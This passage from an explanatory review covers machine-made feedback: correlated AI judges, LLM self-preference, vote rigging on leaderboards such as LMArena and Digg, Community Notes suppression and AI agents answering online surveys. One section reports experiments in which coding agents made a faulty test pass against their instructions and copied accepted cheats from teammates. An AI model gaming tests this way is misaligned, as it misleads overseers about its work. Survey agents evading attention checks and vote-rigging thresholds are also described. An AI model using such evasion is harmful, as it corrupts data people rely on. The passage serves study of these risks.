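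Zhao and colleagues show that random variation in raters' scores does not change where the loop ends if the scores vary equally for every output. Unequal variation can change which output wins. Suppose opinions about one output follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, while everyone agrees about the rest. With many candidates, the variation multiplies that output's average weight by e^0.5, or about 1.65, because its enthusiasts add more weight than its critics remove. It can then beat an output that people like slightly more on average.

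Whether a rater's habit adds noise or bias can also depend on how the developer collects the feedback. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) asked language models to compare pairs of answers in both orders. The verdict changed with the order in 55.4% of cases, more often than if it had been decided by coin flips. A rater who favours the first answer adds noise if the developer shuffles the answers, but adds a bias towards the new model if that model's answer always comes first.

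Wei and Zhang's random reversals did more harm in practice than the theory of noise suggests. One possible reason is that a reward model fitted to a limited number of noisy comparisons makes particular mistakes, and every choice based on it in that round repeats them, so noise in the comparisons can act as a bias on the model.

If machine feedback agrees with people's, so that v equals w, φ drops out of the update and the model ends up where people's feedback alone would have taken it. This is the argument for using AI feedback openly when somebody has checked it against people's judgements. It also means that the machine share alone is a poor guide to the damage. In this model, a 60% share that agrees with people is harmless, but a 5% share that strongly favours one option can determine the outcome where people are indifferent.

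### Why a thousand machine ratings may be worth five

Even accurate machine ratings add less evidence than their number suggests, because their mistakes tend to coincide. If n ratings each have an error of variance σ² and any two errors have correlation ρ, the variance of their average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\bigl[1+(n-1)\rho\bigr]$$

Independent ratings would give σ² divided by their number. The n correlated ratings are therefore worth

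$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. For 1,000 ratings with ρ = 0.2, this is 1,000/200.8, or about 5. The value can never exceed 1/ρ, so a million such ratings would also be worth about 5.

| Number of ratings | Worth at ρ = 0.02 | Worth at ρ = 0.2 | Worth at ρ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.5 | 3.6 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 33.6 | 4.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 47.7 | 5.0 | 2.5 |

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured this correlation for nine language models from seven companies. The models judged how one sentence relates to another, for example whether it follows from it, on 1,000 items, each already labelled by 100 people. Kohli counted disagreement with the human majority as an error and found an average correlation of 0.391, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas nine independent judges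 would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges.

Using models from different companies helped little. In Kohli's panel, the three most strongly correlated pairs of judges each combined models from two different companies. Standard ways of weighting the judges closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges, even when the method could learn each judge's accuracy from the correct answers.

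People's errors coincide too. Kohli estimated that ten human labels are equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, which implies correlations of roughly 0.08 to 0.16. By the same formula, even a very large crowd would be equivalent to only 6 to 12 independent people on these tasks, though that is still about two to five times the models' ceiling of about 2.6. The estimate rests on labels drawn at random from the pooled answers, and sentence classification is a narrower task than rating a chatbot, so the ratio may differ elsewhere.

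A system that counts correlated ratings as if they were independent gives them too much weight. Suppose an answer receives independent ratings from 50 people and 1,000 machine ratings that correlate with each other at ρ = 0.2. A plain average gives the machine ratings 95% of the weight, although they hold a tenth as much information as the people's. If both groups are right on average and equally noisy, the best weighting gives the people 91%. To use it, the developer must know which ratings are correlated.

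The formula covers only errors that vary from item to item. If every model slightly overrates long answers, that shared bias remains in the average even when the other errors cancel, and n_eff does not reflect it.

### Raters related to the model they rate

Machine raters in a live product will often run on the model that the feedback trains, or on a related one. An agent that uses an assistant on somebody's behalf may run on that assistant's model, and a crowdworker who pastes a task into a chatbot may choose the most popular one. If such raters give higher ratings to the model's own style of writing, their bias is predictable, and training on their feedback reinforces that style.

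Measuring this preference takes care, because a judge that ranks its own answers first may have written the best ones. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares each model's scores for its own answers with reference judgements of their quality. Awuni and colleagues instead held the answers fixed and changed the judge. They had each of four open-weight model families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) judge every pairing, for 9,312 judgements in all. Yi's answers received 49.7% of the available points from Yi judges and 42.1% from the others. All four families scored their own answers higher than the other families did, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points.

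Simply comparing how much a judge supports its own family with how much it supports others would have been misleading. This method made Qwen, which wrote the strongest answers, look highly biased and Yi look unbiased. Adding human verdicts on the same answers did not reduce the family effect, so differences in quality probably do not explain it, although the human raters often disagreed.

Familiarity explains more of the family effect. A judge assigned about twice as much probability to the words in its own family's answers as to those in other answers, and when the researchers controlled for this predictability, the family effect shrank by 61%. This statistical association does not prove that predictability causes the preference. The models date from 2024 and none of them judged its own text, so the figures are weak evidence of the size of the effect in current systems.

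Newer evidence from medicine supports this. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports that every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than outside judges ranked the same answer, and favoured answers from its own model family by about as much. Hiding which model wrote an answer, an obvious safeguard, made almost no difference, and the preference was slightly weaker when judges could see the names. This fits a preference for familiar text better than a deliberate preference for their own or related models. Recognition may still contribute, since *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) cites earlier work in which models that were better at recognising their own output also favoured it more.

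In the closed loop, the model writes some answers in its habitual style and some in other styles. Raters that run on related models tend to prefer the habitual style. The reward model learns to score that style higher, and training makes it more common. When the developer releases the new model, the style is even more familiar to the agents that run on it.

Even a small preference for familiar answers can make them dominate if the loop runs long enough. Suppose machine raters compare two answers at a time and pick the familiar one 55% of the time. If familiar answers start at half of the output and every round retrains on the picks, they reach 90% after about 22 rounds. If machines make only a fifth of the choices and people have no preference, it takes about 110 rounds. These figures are calculated for an idealised loop, and neither the medical judges nor Awuni and colleagues' panel was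 used to train a model. The closest evidence that the loop strengthens the preference is second-hand. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* describes earlier work in which models that repeatedly revised their own text increasingly preferred it.

People can break this loop if they dislike the habitual style, because they will then tend to choose answers without it. By the same reasoning as in the two-answer example, the outcome depends on how strongly they dislike the style and how much of the feedback they provide.

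### Changing users and watchful developers

Ferbach et al. and Wei & Zhang both assume that the model learns the selected data perfectly, that people's tastes stay fixed, and that the developer repeats the same step forever.

People's tastes change, and *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this by letting users' preferences move towards the model's average output after every round. Without reference data, the loop can then settle on almost any single output, provided it has a large enough early advantage in both the model and users' preferences. On CIFAR-10, airplanes grew from about 10% of the pictures to over 95% in 20 rounds when users initially preferred airplanes, and cats came to dominate when users initially preferred cats. With 90% real pictures, both runs stayed close to an even mix.

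In that experiment, users' tastes moved only 1% of the way towards the output in each round, so most of the effect came from selection. Varying that rate did not change the basic pattern. Machine raters could adapt much faster than people, because an agent's tastes change as soon as its owner switches it to a new model.

Models also learn from one another. Ferbach and colleagues found that more human selection always helps a model that trains only on its own output. In *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026) proved that it does not always help when two models train on each other's output. Selecting more of the first model's data changes the second model, whose output is then used to train the first, and this indirect effect can outweigh the direct benefit. So a developer could collect more sincere human feedback and get a model that suits its users less well.

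The theorems describe what happens after endless repetition, but developers also step in. OpenAI began to withdraw its flattering update to GPT-4o after three days. Wei and colleagues include a limited form of intervention, where the developer chooses the reference data in advance. They wanted each of four rare classes to make up at least 8% of the output. All four fell short when half the training mix was real pictures spread evenly over all classes. When the real pictures were chosen to meet the target, all four stayed above 8%, even though only a third of the mix was real.

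Developers usually intervene in feedback training by collecting fresh comparisons of the current model's answers and retraining the reward model on them. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, show how this can fail even if the ratings are correct. The model learns to produce answers that the reward model overrates. Those answers then fill the next training set, and a reward model too simple to represent what people want may keep the same errors after retraining, or develop worse ones. Their remedy adjusts the model's training to account for how its answers will change the next reward model. In a test with a one-billion-parameter language model, it produced better answers than the standard procedure.

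## What happens when many AI systems rely on the same votes and ratings?

Suppose a thousand companies each have an AI agent that must choose a language model. If every agent tests the candidates itself and has a 10% chance of picking a bad one, about 100 agents choose badly, and the results of the other 900 show that better models exist. If all the agents instead use the same public ranking, and the ranking has a 10% chance of being wrong, the expected number of bad choices is still 100, but there is a 90% chance that no agent chooses badly and a 10% chance that all thousand do. This corresponds to a correlation of 1 in the formula for correlated raters, so the thousand choices provide only as much information as one.

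AI agents that read the same score coordinate without exchanging messages. Shared scores are often meant to work this way, because they save each reader the work of testing. But anyone who corrupts the score misleads every reader at once, and the effort required does not grow with the number of readers. Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) note in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* that public rankings influence which models people adopt, and that some systems use similar scores to send each query to a suitable model.

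### One operator, many accounts

If 1,000 people split 550 to 450 between two options, one operator with 101 accounts can reverse the result by giving the losing option 551 votes, while supplying only 9% of the new total. This is a Sybil attack, and it takes fewer accounts when the vote is closer. Reversing a 510 to 490 result takes 21 accounts, or 2% of the new total, while reversing a 750 to 250 result takes 501, or a third. An operator who can take over accounts that have already voted needs about half as many, because each switched vote also takes one away from the leader.

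*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) describes the problem for peer-to-peer networks, in which many computers work together without a central server. Such networks use redundancy, for example by storing a file on several computers, so that one faulty or hostile machine does little harm. This fails if the several computers are really one computer using several names. The paper shows that without a central authority to vouch for identities, such attacks are always possible, except under unrealistic assumptions, such as all participants having about equal resources.

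### Digg

Kevin Rose founded Digg in 2004 as a site where users' votes decide which links rise to the top. In 2025 he and Alexis Ohanian, a co-founder of Digg's old rival Reddit, announced a relaunch. The Verge reported that Rose expected AI to take over the "janitorial work" of moderators. The new site opened to the public in January 2026.

Chief executive Justin Mezzell wrote in Digg's *A Hard Reset, and What Comes Next* that spammers noticed as soon as the beta opened that links on Digg still carried weight in Google's search ranking. Votes on Digg could therefore help to move Google's ranking, a second shared score that far more people use. Within hours, the site also attracted more AI agents and automated accounts than the team had expected. Digg banned tens of thousands of accounts, using its own tools and those of outside vendors, but still could not trust its votes. Mezzell wrote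 that a site in this position has "lost the foundation a community platform is built on". In March, two months after opening, Digg closed the beta and cut much of its staff.

The number of banned accounts does not show what share of the votes was false. That share could have been small, since the result in the example above was wrong even though 91% of the votes were honest. A new site is also an easy target because it has few real voters.

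Bots alone may not have closed Digg, though. In the letter, Mezzell also blames the pull of established platforms, and Slashdot lists weak growth as a cause besides bots. A company with too few users has some reason to stress causes that were not its fault. Digg said it would rebuild the site.

### How many votes move a leaderboard?

Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, is the best-known public ranking of language models. A visitor enters a prompt, receives answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site fits the Bradley-Terry model to all the votes and ranks the language models by their scores.

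Several groups have used Chatbot Arena's public voting records to simulate manipulation. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) estimated how many dishonest votes would move a model to the top of the leaderboard. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) found that a few hundred could improve a model's rank. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of manipulation. Oyarhoseini and colleagues searched for the smallest change that would put a different model in first place.

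| Simulation | Votes already recorded | Manipulated votes added | Effect on rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 19,307 involving the promoted model | 1,880 | From 4th to 1st |
| Huang and colleagues | 47,703 involving the promoted model | 3,127 | From 5th to 1st |
| Min and colleagues | About 1.7 million in all | 20,000 | Up about 10 places on average, in ideal conditions |
| Fleisig and colleagues | About 100,000 in all | Under 2,000 | Up 2 to 3 places |
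| Fleisig and colleagues | About 100,000 in all | Up to 10,000 | Up as many as 20 places |
| Oyarhoseini and colleagues | 57,477 in all | 9 | A new model in 1st place |

The figure of nine votes is less alarming than it looks because it means the top two models were almost tied, and a reader who picks the wrong one loses little. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) changed the top of a ranking by removing 0.003% of the real votes, without adding any false ones. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues required the new model to lead by more than the statistical uncertainty, they needed about 13 times as many changes on average. In three of their seven datasets, adding votes equal to 5% of the total did not change the leader. But a program that reads only the ranks treats a near tie the same as a clear lead.

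Larger leaderboards are somewhat harder to manipulate. Fleisig and colleagues found that the number of votes needed to manipulate a leaderboard grows roughly in proportion to its size. LMArena's main text ranking has more than five million votes, so a gain that takes 2,000 votes in their data might take 100,000 there. LMArena's code and search rankings are closer in size to their dataset. An attacker would also have had to go through about 120,000 comparisons to cast the 1,880 votes in Huang and colleagues' simulation, because most comparisons did not involve the target model.

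None of the groups manipulated the live site, and in January 2025 Chatbot Arena's operators knew of no attempts to do so. The site already had bot protection and limits on how fast a user could vote, and the operators were adding logins and more bot checks. Min and colleagues tested a filter that discards votes contradicting the models' past results. The filter reduced the average gain in rank from about ten places to six or seven, but it would also discard honest votes for a model that is better than its past results suggest.

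Fleisig and colleagues expect verified logins to make dishonest voting harder, because an attacker would then have to coordinate many people. But their largest shift, 45 places, required no dishonest votes. It came from changing which models and prompts the voters compared, so every voter could have been a verified person giving a sincere opinion. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) describe another distortion without false votes in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. Companies test many private versions of a model and publish only the best result, according to the paper. LMArena disputes parts of their account in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*.

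### Agents that copy what passed

Agents can also take cues from each other's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, fixing the design and predictions of each experiment in advance. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade writing code to get around the tests and told the agent to report any task it could not complete. Vaid counted an agent as cheating if it made the faulty test pass. Among agents working alone, 7% cheated.

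In teams, agents could open a file of their teammates' earlier code. Software labelled code as accepted if it passed the visible tests, including the faulty test. When the file contained an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents cheated, compared with 4% when it contained only honest work.

Those two figures probably exaggerate the effect of the file. They come from live teams, and a problem that is easy to cheat on would produce both more cheats in the file and more cheating by the agents who opened it. Vaid avoided this in another experiment by planting the file's contents. One accepted cheat then raised cheating from 44% to 96% in the same model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and from 9% to 86% in the older GPT-4.1. Luna agents cheated 44% of the time even with no cheat to copy, probably because their instructions mentioned that code passing the visible tests would count as accepted. In a separate test, that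 sentence alone led 30 of 68 single agents to cheat, compared with 4 of 68 agents who had an empty file and no such sentence.

Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where the file contained an accepted cheat.

Part of the effect came from the label, which agents often cited in their written reasoning as a sign that cheating was allowed. The file also showed them a method that worked, and correcting the label left that method in place. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, 68% still cheated. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then had the cheat in their file also cheated.

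Warnings worked better when they came early. Without a warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated when the file contained one unlabelled cheat. One chat message from an honest agent about the faulty test reduced that number to 12, and two messages reduced it to 2. Once the file labelled the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

Deleting false votes from a shared score may not undo their effects, because agents may already have acted on the old score. Among agents in Vaid's experiments whose first file had contained an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem with an empty file, compared with 32% of those whose first file had been empty. The difference almost disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, so restarting an agent may undo much of the influence.

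Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent received the latest code of six neighbours without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. The share of cheating agents rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when the planted honest agents stayed silent, but reached 12% when they posted warnings. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one. However, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem.

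These experiments involved no people, so they did not test human verification as a remedy. A person who rejected every cheat might do no better than the AI reviewer if the rejected code stayed in the file. People could help more by keeping bad work from gaining acceptance in the first place. Vaid similarly recommends accepting code only after it passes tests that the agents cannot see.

### Errors that pass between models

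Vaid's agents kept the same parameters throughout, and whether an accepted cheat would have a lasting effect if it entered training data is still an open question. Campedelli (2025), in *A Criminology of Machines*, offers a simple model of how errors might pass between AI systems through training. It concerns text rather than votes. Each system i trains on a mixture of human data H and the output S of all the systems, including its own:

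$$D_i = \alpha_i H + (1-\alpha_i)\sum_j w_{ij}S_j$$

Here α is the human share of the training data, and w_ij is the weight that system i gives to the output of system j. If every system can influence every other, even indirectly, an error in one can eventually reach all of them. Campedelli assumes, but does not prove, that systems drift away from human behaviour as the human share falls, and suggests that interaction between systems may speed up this drift.

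A simple calculation supports the claim that interaction spreads errors, but not the claim that it speeds them up. Suppose a system's behaviour is the average of its training data, and one system picks up one new unit of error every round. With 10% human data, it settles 10 units away from human behaviour if it trains alone. If it shares all synthetic data equally with a second system that makes no errors of its own, it settles 5.5 units away and the second system settles 4.5 units away. Sharing spreads the error, but the total is still 10. The share of human data matters much more, because with 1% human data the total would be 100. Interaction would increase the total only if systems did more than average what they receive, as Vaid's agents did when a single accepted cheat led almost all of them to cheat.

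### Machines write, people rate

Community Notes, where AI systems may write notes but only people rate them, needs a way to measure agreement across viewpoints. As Li and colleagues explain, its algorithm predicts the rating that user u gives to note n as

$$r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

The term μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and i_u is how generous this user's ratings are. The algorithm infers the user's viewpoint, f_u, from past ratings, and f_n measures how strongly the note appeals to one side. The note's helpfulness score is i_n, its remaining appeal regardless of viewpoint.

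For example, 100 raters might include 90 with a viewpoint of +1 and 10 with a viewpoint of −1, with μ at 0.5 and no rater unusually generous. If 90% of the larger group and 10% of the smaller one find a partisan note helpful, it gets 82 helpful ratings. If 70% of each group find another note helpful, it gets 70. A simple count would favour the partisan note, but the formula attributes that note's support to viewpoint and gives it a score of 0, while the broadly liked note gets 0.2.

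This makes it hard to promote a note with fake accounts from one side. If 101 more accounts joined the large camp and all voted for the partisan note, its score would rise only to about 0.03. Suppressing a note can be much easier. If just ten accounts that usually vote with the small camp rejected the broadly liked note, its support in that camp would halve to 35% and its score would fall from 0.2 to about 0.03. The real algorithm has further safeguards, but *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) tested it on more than 15,000 artificial datasets and found that coordinated raters could still completely suppress the notes they targeted while leaving most others alone.

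Ratings also influence the largest AI writer at several points. According to Miller and colleagues, past ratings help train the models that choose posts, draft notes and filter out weak drafts. One filter compares each draft with the 100 most recent successes and the 100 most recent failures. Another model deletes notes that are doing badly, sometimes after only three ratings. A burst of dishonest ratings could therefore remove a note before most people could rate it, and also affect which notes the AI writes next.

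Before the first AI writers joined, Li and colleagues named four risks, including that machines would produce more notes than people could rate. Miller and colleagues report that the largest AI writer has so far produced about half of the published notes while using only 22% of all ratings. In the year after AI writers joined, the daily number of published notes grew by 86%.

Another risk was that human writers would lose interest. Of the posts with a published note, 42% had only AI-written proposals. Miller and colleagues take this to mean that people were satisfied with the AI's note and didn't need to write their own, but the figure would be the same if writers had become discouraged. People still contribute a good deal, since 30% of the posts had only human proposals. Li and colleagues also feared that AI writers would settle on one bland, inoffensive style, because a formula that rewards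 broad appeal encourages this.

Their remaining concern was that AI systems might learn to write notes that are persuasive but wrong. The available results don't show whether this happens, because they use the ratings themselves as the measure of success. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) reports a field test in which raters judged 13.07% of an AI writer's notes helpful, a higher rate than 84.7% of human writers achieved. Only 1.12% of the AI's notes received an unhelpful verdict, compared with 4.13% of human notes. The AI's notes tended to arrive later and collect fewer ratings, which may have kept some from receiving any verdict.

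To protect the ratings, Li and colleagues recommend checking that each account belongs to a different person, limiting the influence of any one account and looking for coordinated voting. These measures would make it harder to suppress notes with fake accounts, but the formula would still give a high score to a polished, false note that persuades genuine raters in both camps. To address this, Li and colleagues suggest helping raters check the claims, for example by having one AI system argue against a note and another defend it before a person decides.

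## How much online feedback is machine-made today?

Miller and colleagues report that one AI writer proposed 41% of Community Notes in June 2026, which they could measure because X labels AI-written notes. Ratings carry no such label, so researchers have to estimate what share of them comes from machines. The best estimates are for paid online tasks and surveys, where researchers can choose the questions and record how people type.

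Some of these estimates count people who used a chatbot to help them answer, and others count software agents that answered with no person involved. A platform where a third of people consult chatbots may have no agents at all. Researchers have also tested whether an agent could answer undetected, but those experiments don't measure how often agents take real surveys.

### People who answer with a chatbot's help

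Crowdworkers usually earn a fixed fee per task, so using a chatbot to save time raises their hourly pay. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) estimated in *Artificial Artificial Intelligence* that, around June 2023, half a year after ChatGPT's release, workers on Mechanical Turk had used AI for 33 to 46% of the summaries they submitted. The researchers paid 44 workers to summarise medical abstracts and trained a classifier to tell ChatGPT's summaries from ones people had written before ChatGPT existed. The classifier rated 21 of the 46 new summaries (46%) as more likely than not to be ChatGPT's, and 15 (33%) as at least 98% likely.

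With so few summaries, the statistical uncertainty range is 20% to 61%. People also had a reason to use AI for this task, because condensing a medical abstract is tedious and a chatbot can do it easily.

*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) was a larger follow-up that used Prolific, a company that recruits people for paid research. It estimated AI use at about 30% among 168 workers given the same kind of task. A second experiment split 720 workers into nine groups to test ways of discouraging AI use. With no restrictions, the estimate was 27.6%. With either a direct request not to use AI or disabled copy-paste alone, it was about 24%. It fell to 15.9% when workers received the request and saw the abstract only as an image, which they could not copy as text. Combining the request with disabled copy-paste worked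 about equally well.

The summaries that the classifier attributed to AI kept 40% of the keywords that carried essential information, compared with 31% for the others, but they were also more alike. They may suit a developer who is buying summaries, but this similarity is a problem for one who wants independent opinions, because similar answers add less information than their number suggests.

Asking people whether they used AI gives a less reliable figure. In the follow-up, 31 workers had finished impossibly fast or pasted in leftovers from the ChatGPT website, but only 11 of them admitted using AI. In a later survey of around 800 Prolific participants, described by the Stanford Graduate School of Business, about a third said they had used AI at some point to help with open-ended questions, but fewer than 10% did so very frequently. The share of answers written with AI's help could therefore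 be much smaller than a third.

Pasting is also an uncertain sign of chatbot use. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot study on Prolific in which 45% of participants copied or pasted something on a page with one open-ended question. Some had plainly used a chatbot, such as one whose answer included "I don't experience confusion in the same way humans do". Others may have copied the question into a translator or moved their own text around.

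More recent figures vary widely by platform. In July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, asked 250 people about drones and privacy. They flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk for writing at least one answer with AI, based on pasting and other behaviour. They found no AI use among 50 Prolific participants whom they asked to avoid it.

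The difference between 30% on Prolific in 2023 and 8% in 2025 does not establish a trend, because summarising a medical paper, the 2023 task, takes more effort than giving an opinion on drones, the 2025 task. The samples are also small, and Xu and Malkin could not confirm who had used AI. Kuruvila, Naidu and Song (2026) have registered a study, *Measuring Economic Determinants of AI Use in Online Data Markets*, which has about 3,000 Prolific participants and runs until the end of 2026.

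### Why 44 out of 100 researchers is not a rate

*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language technology, between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowdworkers, 44 had observed AI-written ones.

The 44% is a share of researchers, not of answers, and a researcher who noticed a single suspicious answer in five years counts as much as one whose data came mostly from machines. If AI wrote 2% of all answers and every researcher had collected 200, about 98% of researchers would have at least one AI-written answer, because the chance of having none is 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 2%.

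The count can also be too low, since researchers cannot report what they failed to notice. Only five of the 44 had used automatic detection tools. The most common clues were a chatbot-like style and suspicious speed. Sixty percent of researchers with more than five years' experience had observed AI-written answers, perhaps because they recognise them more easily or have collected more data.

Nine of the 155 researchers surveyed, or 5.8%, said they had used AI to fill in parts of the survey.

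### What an undetected agent proves

Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, started the dispute about AI agents that complete surveys without human help. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (2025), he connected OpenAI's o4-mini to software that reads a survey page and fills it in. The agent had a persona with an age, income and home state, and a memory of its earlier answers. It paused as if reading, moved the mouse and typed one key at a time, with typos.

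The agent passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of attention checks, which are questions meant to catch careless people and simple bots. When one question told humans to type 17 and language models to type the first five digits of pi, the agent typed 17 every time.

404 Media's *A Researcher Made an AI That Completely Breaks the Online Surveys* reports that an AI-generated survey response costs five cents, while a person typically receives $1.50. It also reports that between 10 and 52 fake responses would have been enough to reverse the predicted winner in seven national polls before the 2024 US election.

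None of this shows how many agents take surveys. Westwood infers from survey vendors' use of bot checks that AI fraud is happening, but acknowledges that no precise measure of its scale exists. In their letter *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) press this point by distinguishing an agent that completes a survey after a person gives it the link from one that finds and completes surveys on a commercial platform by itself. The second would also have to open an account, build up a credible history, and avoid showing the same patterns as other agents across many surveys. *PNAS*, which had published Westwood's paper, rejected the letter by Rothschild and colleagues in May 2026, and they posted it themselves.

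Leib Litman, a co-founder of the survey company CloudResearch, compared the difference to that between taking money from a piggy bank and from a bank vault, in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*. Litman has a business interest in what he compared to the vault. Andrew Gordon and David Rothschild, who co-wrote the letter, also have ties to the industry. Gordon works for Prolific, and Rothschild used to advise it.

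The argument is sound within its limits, but it applies poorly to online feedback. A survey platform that pays people has reason to track each account over time, but a thumbs-up button may require only a free login. An agent that presses such a button during another task has no checks to plan for.

### Counting agents on survey platforms

Gordon also led *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, a Prolific-funded study that appeared in April 2026. It recruited 5,200 respondents in 13 samples from ten platforms and checked each respondent's software environment for signs of an agent. The check flagged 11 to 16% of respondents on Mechanical Turk and at most 1% on every other platform. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports totals of about 16% of 400 Mechanical Turk responses and under 1% of about 4,800 others.

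The flagged answers were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension. When the researchers had three AI chatbots take the survey, the chatbots did better than people on nearly every measure. The machines on Mechanical Turk were therefore probably old-fashioned scripted bots. Their answers still count as machine-made feedback, but they are weak evidence that language models are answering surveys there.

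In an earlier trial, Prolific's tool flagged all 125 surveys completed by AI agents and none of the 124 completed by people. With so few cases, the true error rate could still be 2 or 3%, so a flag rate below 1% is possible even if no agents were present. The tool could also have missed some agents, because the five systems tested, each used 25 times, may not resemble an agent built to evade it.

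Westwood, who had declined an invitation to collaborate, objected that Prolific has a financial stake in the result. He also pointed out that outsiders cannot verify it, because the company has not released its tool to them. Two of the study's authors work for Prolific and a third used to advise it. The others told Retraction Watch that the company had not paid them. The study recruited only people with high approval ratings, so its low figures may not hold for less selective samples.

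Westwood's own evidence on prevalence is a 2026 letter with Samuel Frederick, which describes AI contamination of surveys as real and substantial. They audited one platform, using typing speed and pasting as signs of AI. A person who copies from a chatbot can produce the same signs, so the audit can't show how many agents answered without a person involved. Rothschild and colleagues add that the letter omits the questionnaire, the sampling method and the analysis, and that its contamination rate is probably higher than a researcher would see after routine quality controls.

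Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, a team from five universities, have since published a more transparent count in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (2026). They first tried 12 detection tests on AI agents and on 211 people who took the survey in person, then kept the five that agents often failed and people rarely did. On seven platforms, the share of respondents who failed at least one of the five tests ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on Mechanical Turk. The other five platforms fell between 8.6% and 19.6%. In person, 2.4% of respondents failed at least one.

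On Prolific, 12 of 200 respondents failed. At the in-person rate, about five would have failed, but the difference is not statistically significant. On Mechanical Turk, the excess is too large to be due to chance. But some of those who failed may be people who pasted text or looked up answers against the instructions, so the 41% failure rate may overstate the share of agents.

| Study | What it counted | Prolific | Mechanical Turk |
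|---|---|---|---|
| Veselovsky and colleagues, June 2023 | Summaries written with AI | Not studied | 33–46% |
| Veselovsky and colleagues, July 2023 | Summaries written with AI | About 30% | Not studied |
| Xu and Malkin, summer 2025 | People with at least one AI-assisted answer | 8% | 83.7% |
| *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality*, 2026 | Automated respondents | 1% or less | 11–16% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | Respondents who failed a test for agents | 6% | 41% |

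The independent figures support Prolific's claim that agents are rare on its platform, though they don't rule out a rate above 1%. They also consistently show that the worst platform by far is Mechanical Turk, which stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026.

Zhang and colleagues doubt that many agents escaped their tests. Only one agent always did, and its designer knew every test in advance and could practise on the survey. The agent took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with 8.2 for a person, and cost $6.23 to run for a $1 payment. Nobody would use it to earn money, but someone who wanted to change a survey's result might. Producing 52 fake responses would cost $324, plus the cost of obtaining the accounts.

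The suspect responses did change one result. Respondents who failed the tests rated using AI to complete surveys as more ethical (2.47 on average) than those who passed (1.04). Removing the suspect responses lowered the Mechanical Turk average from 2.33 to 1.22, close to the 0.86 average among people tested in person. Some of the removed responses may have come from people who use AI and sincerely see nothing wrong with it.

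### Bad answers that people gave themselves

People have repeatedly mistaken human responses for machine-made ones. Webb and Tangney concluded in a 2022 paper that humans had given less than 3% of the responses in a Mechanical Turk sample. In studies between 2018 and 2023, which the Association for Psychological Science describes, Litman and colleagues tested holders of Mechanical Turk accounts with a record of poor answers. They showed them pictures of objects that have different names in American and Indian English, such as an eggplant, which is called a brinjal in India. The account holders gave the Indian name in 96% of cases. Video interviews then confirmed that people were behind such accounts, many of whom spoke little English.

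Unusual timing has misled researchers too. One group suggested in 2026 that response times in its Prolific data pointed to bots. After a critic replied in *Online behavioral studies are safe for now*, the group conceded in *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI* that its evidence did not establish this.

In *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, Mercer (2026) of the Pew Research Center analysed a November 2024 poll of 11,114 Americans who had volunteered for online surveys. The poll included four questions to which the honest answer is almost certainly no, and 18% of respondents said yes to at least one. One in ten claimed to have visited the International Space Station. Yet only 1% of the written answers looked likely to be AI-generated. Mercer warns that subtler AI answers may have gone unnoticed, and the poll is now two years old.

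Even Westwood thinks the most common kind of fraud is probably still people rushing through surveys for the reward. A developer who finds a high rate of bad feedback therefore can't conclude that machines produced much of it, and removing all the machine-made feedback could leave most of the bad feedback in place.

### Web pages and web traffic

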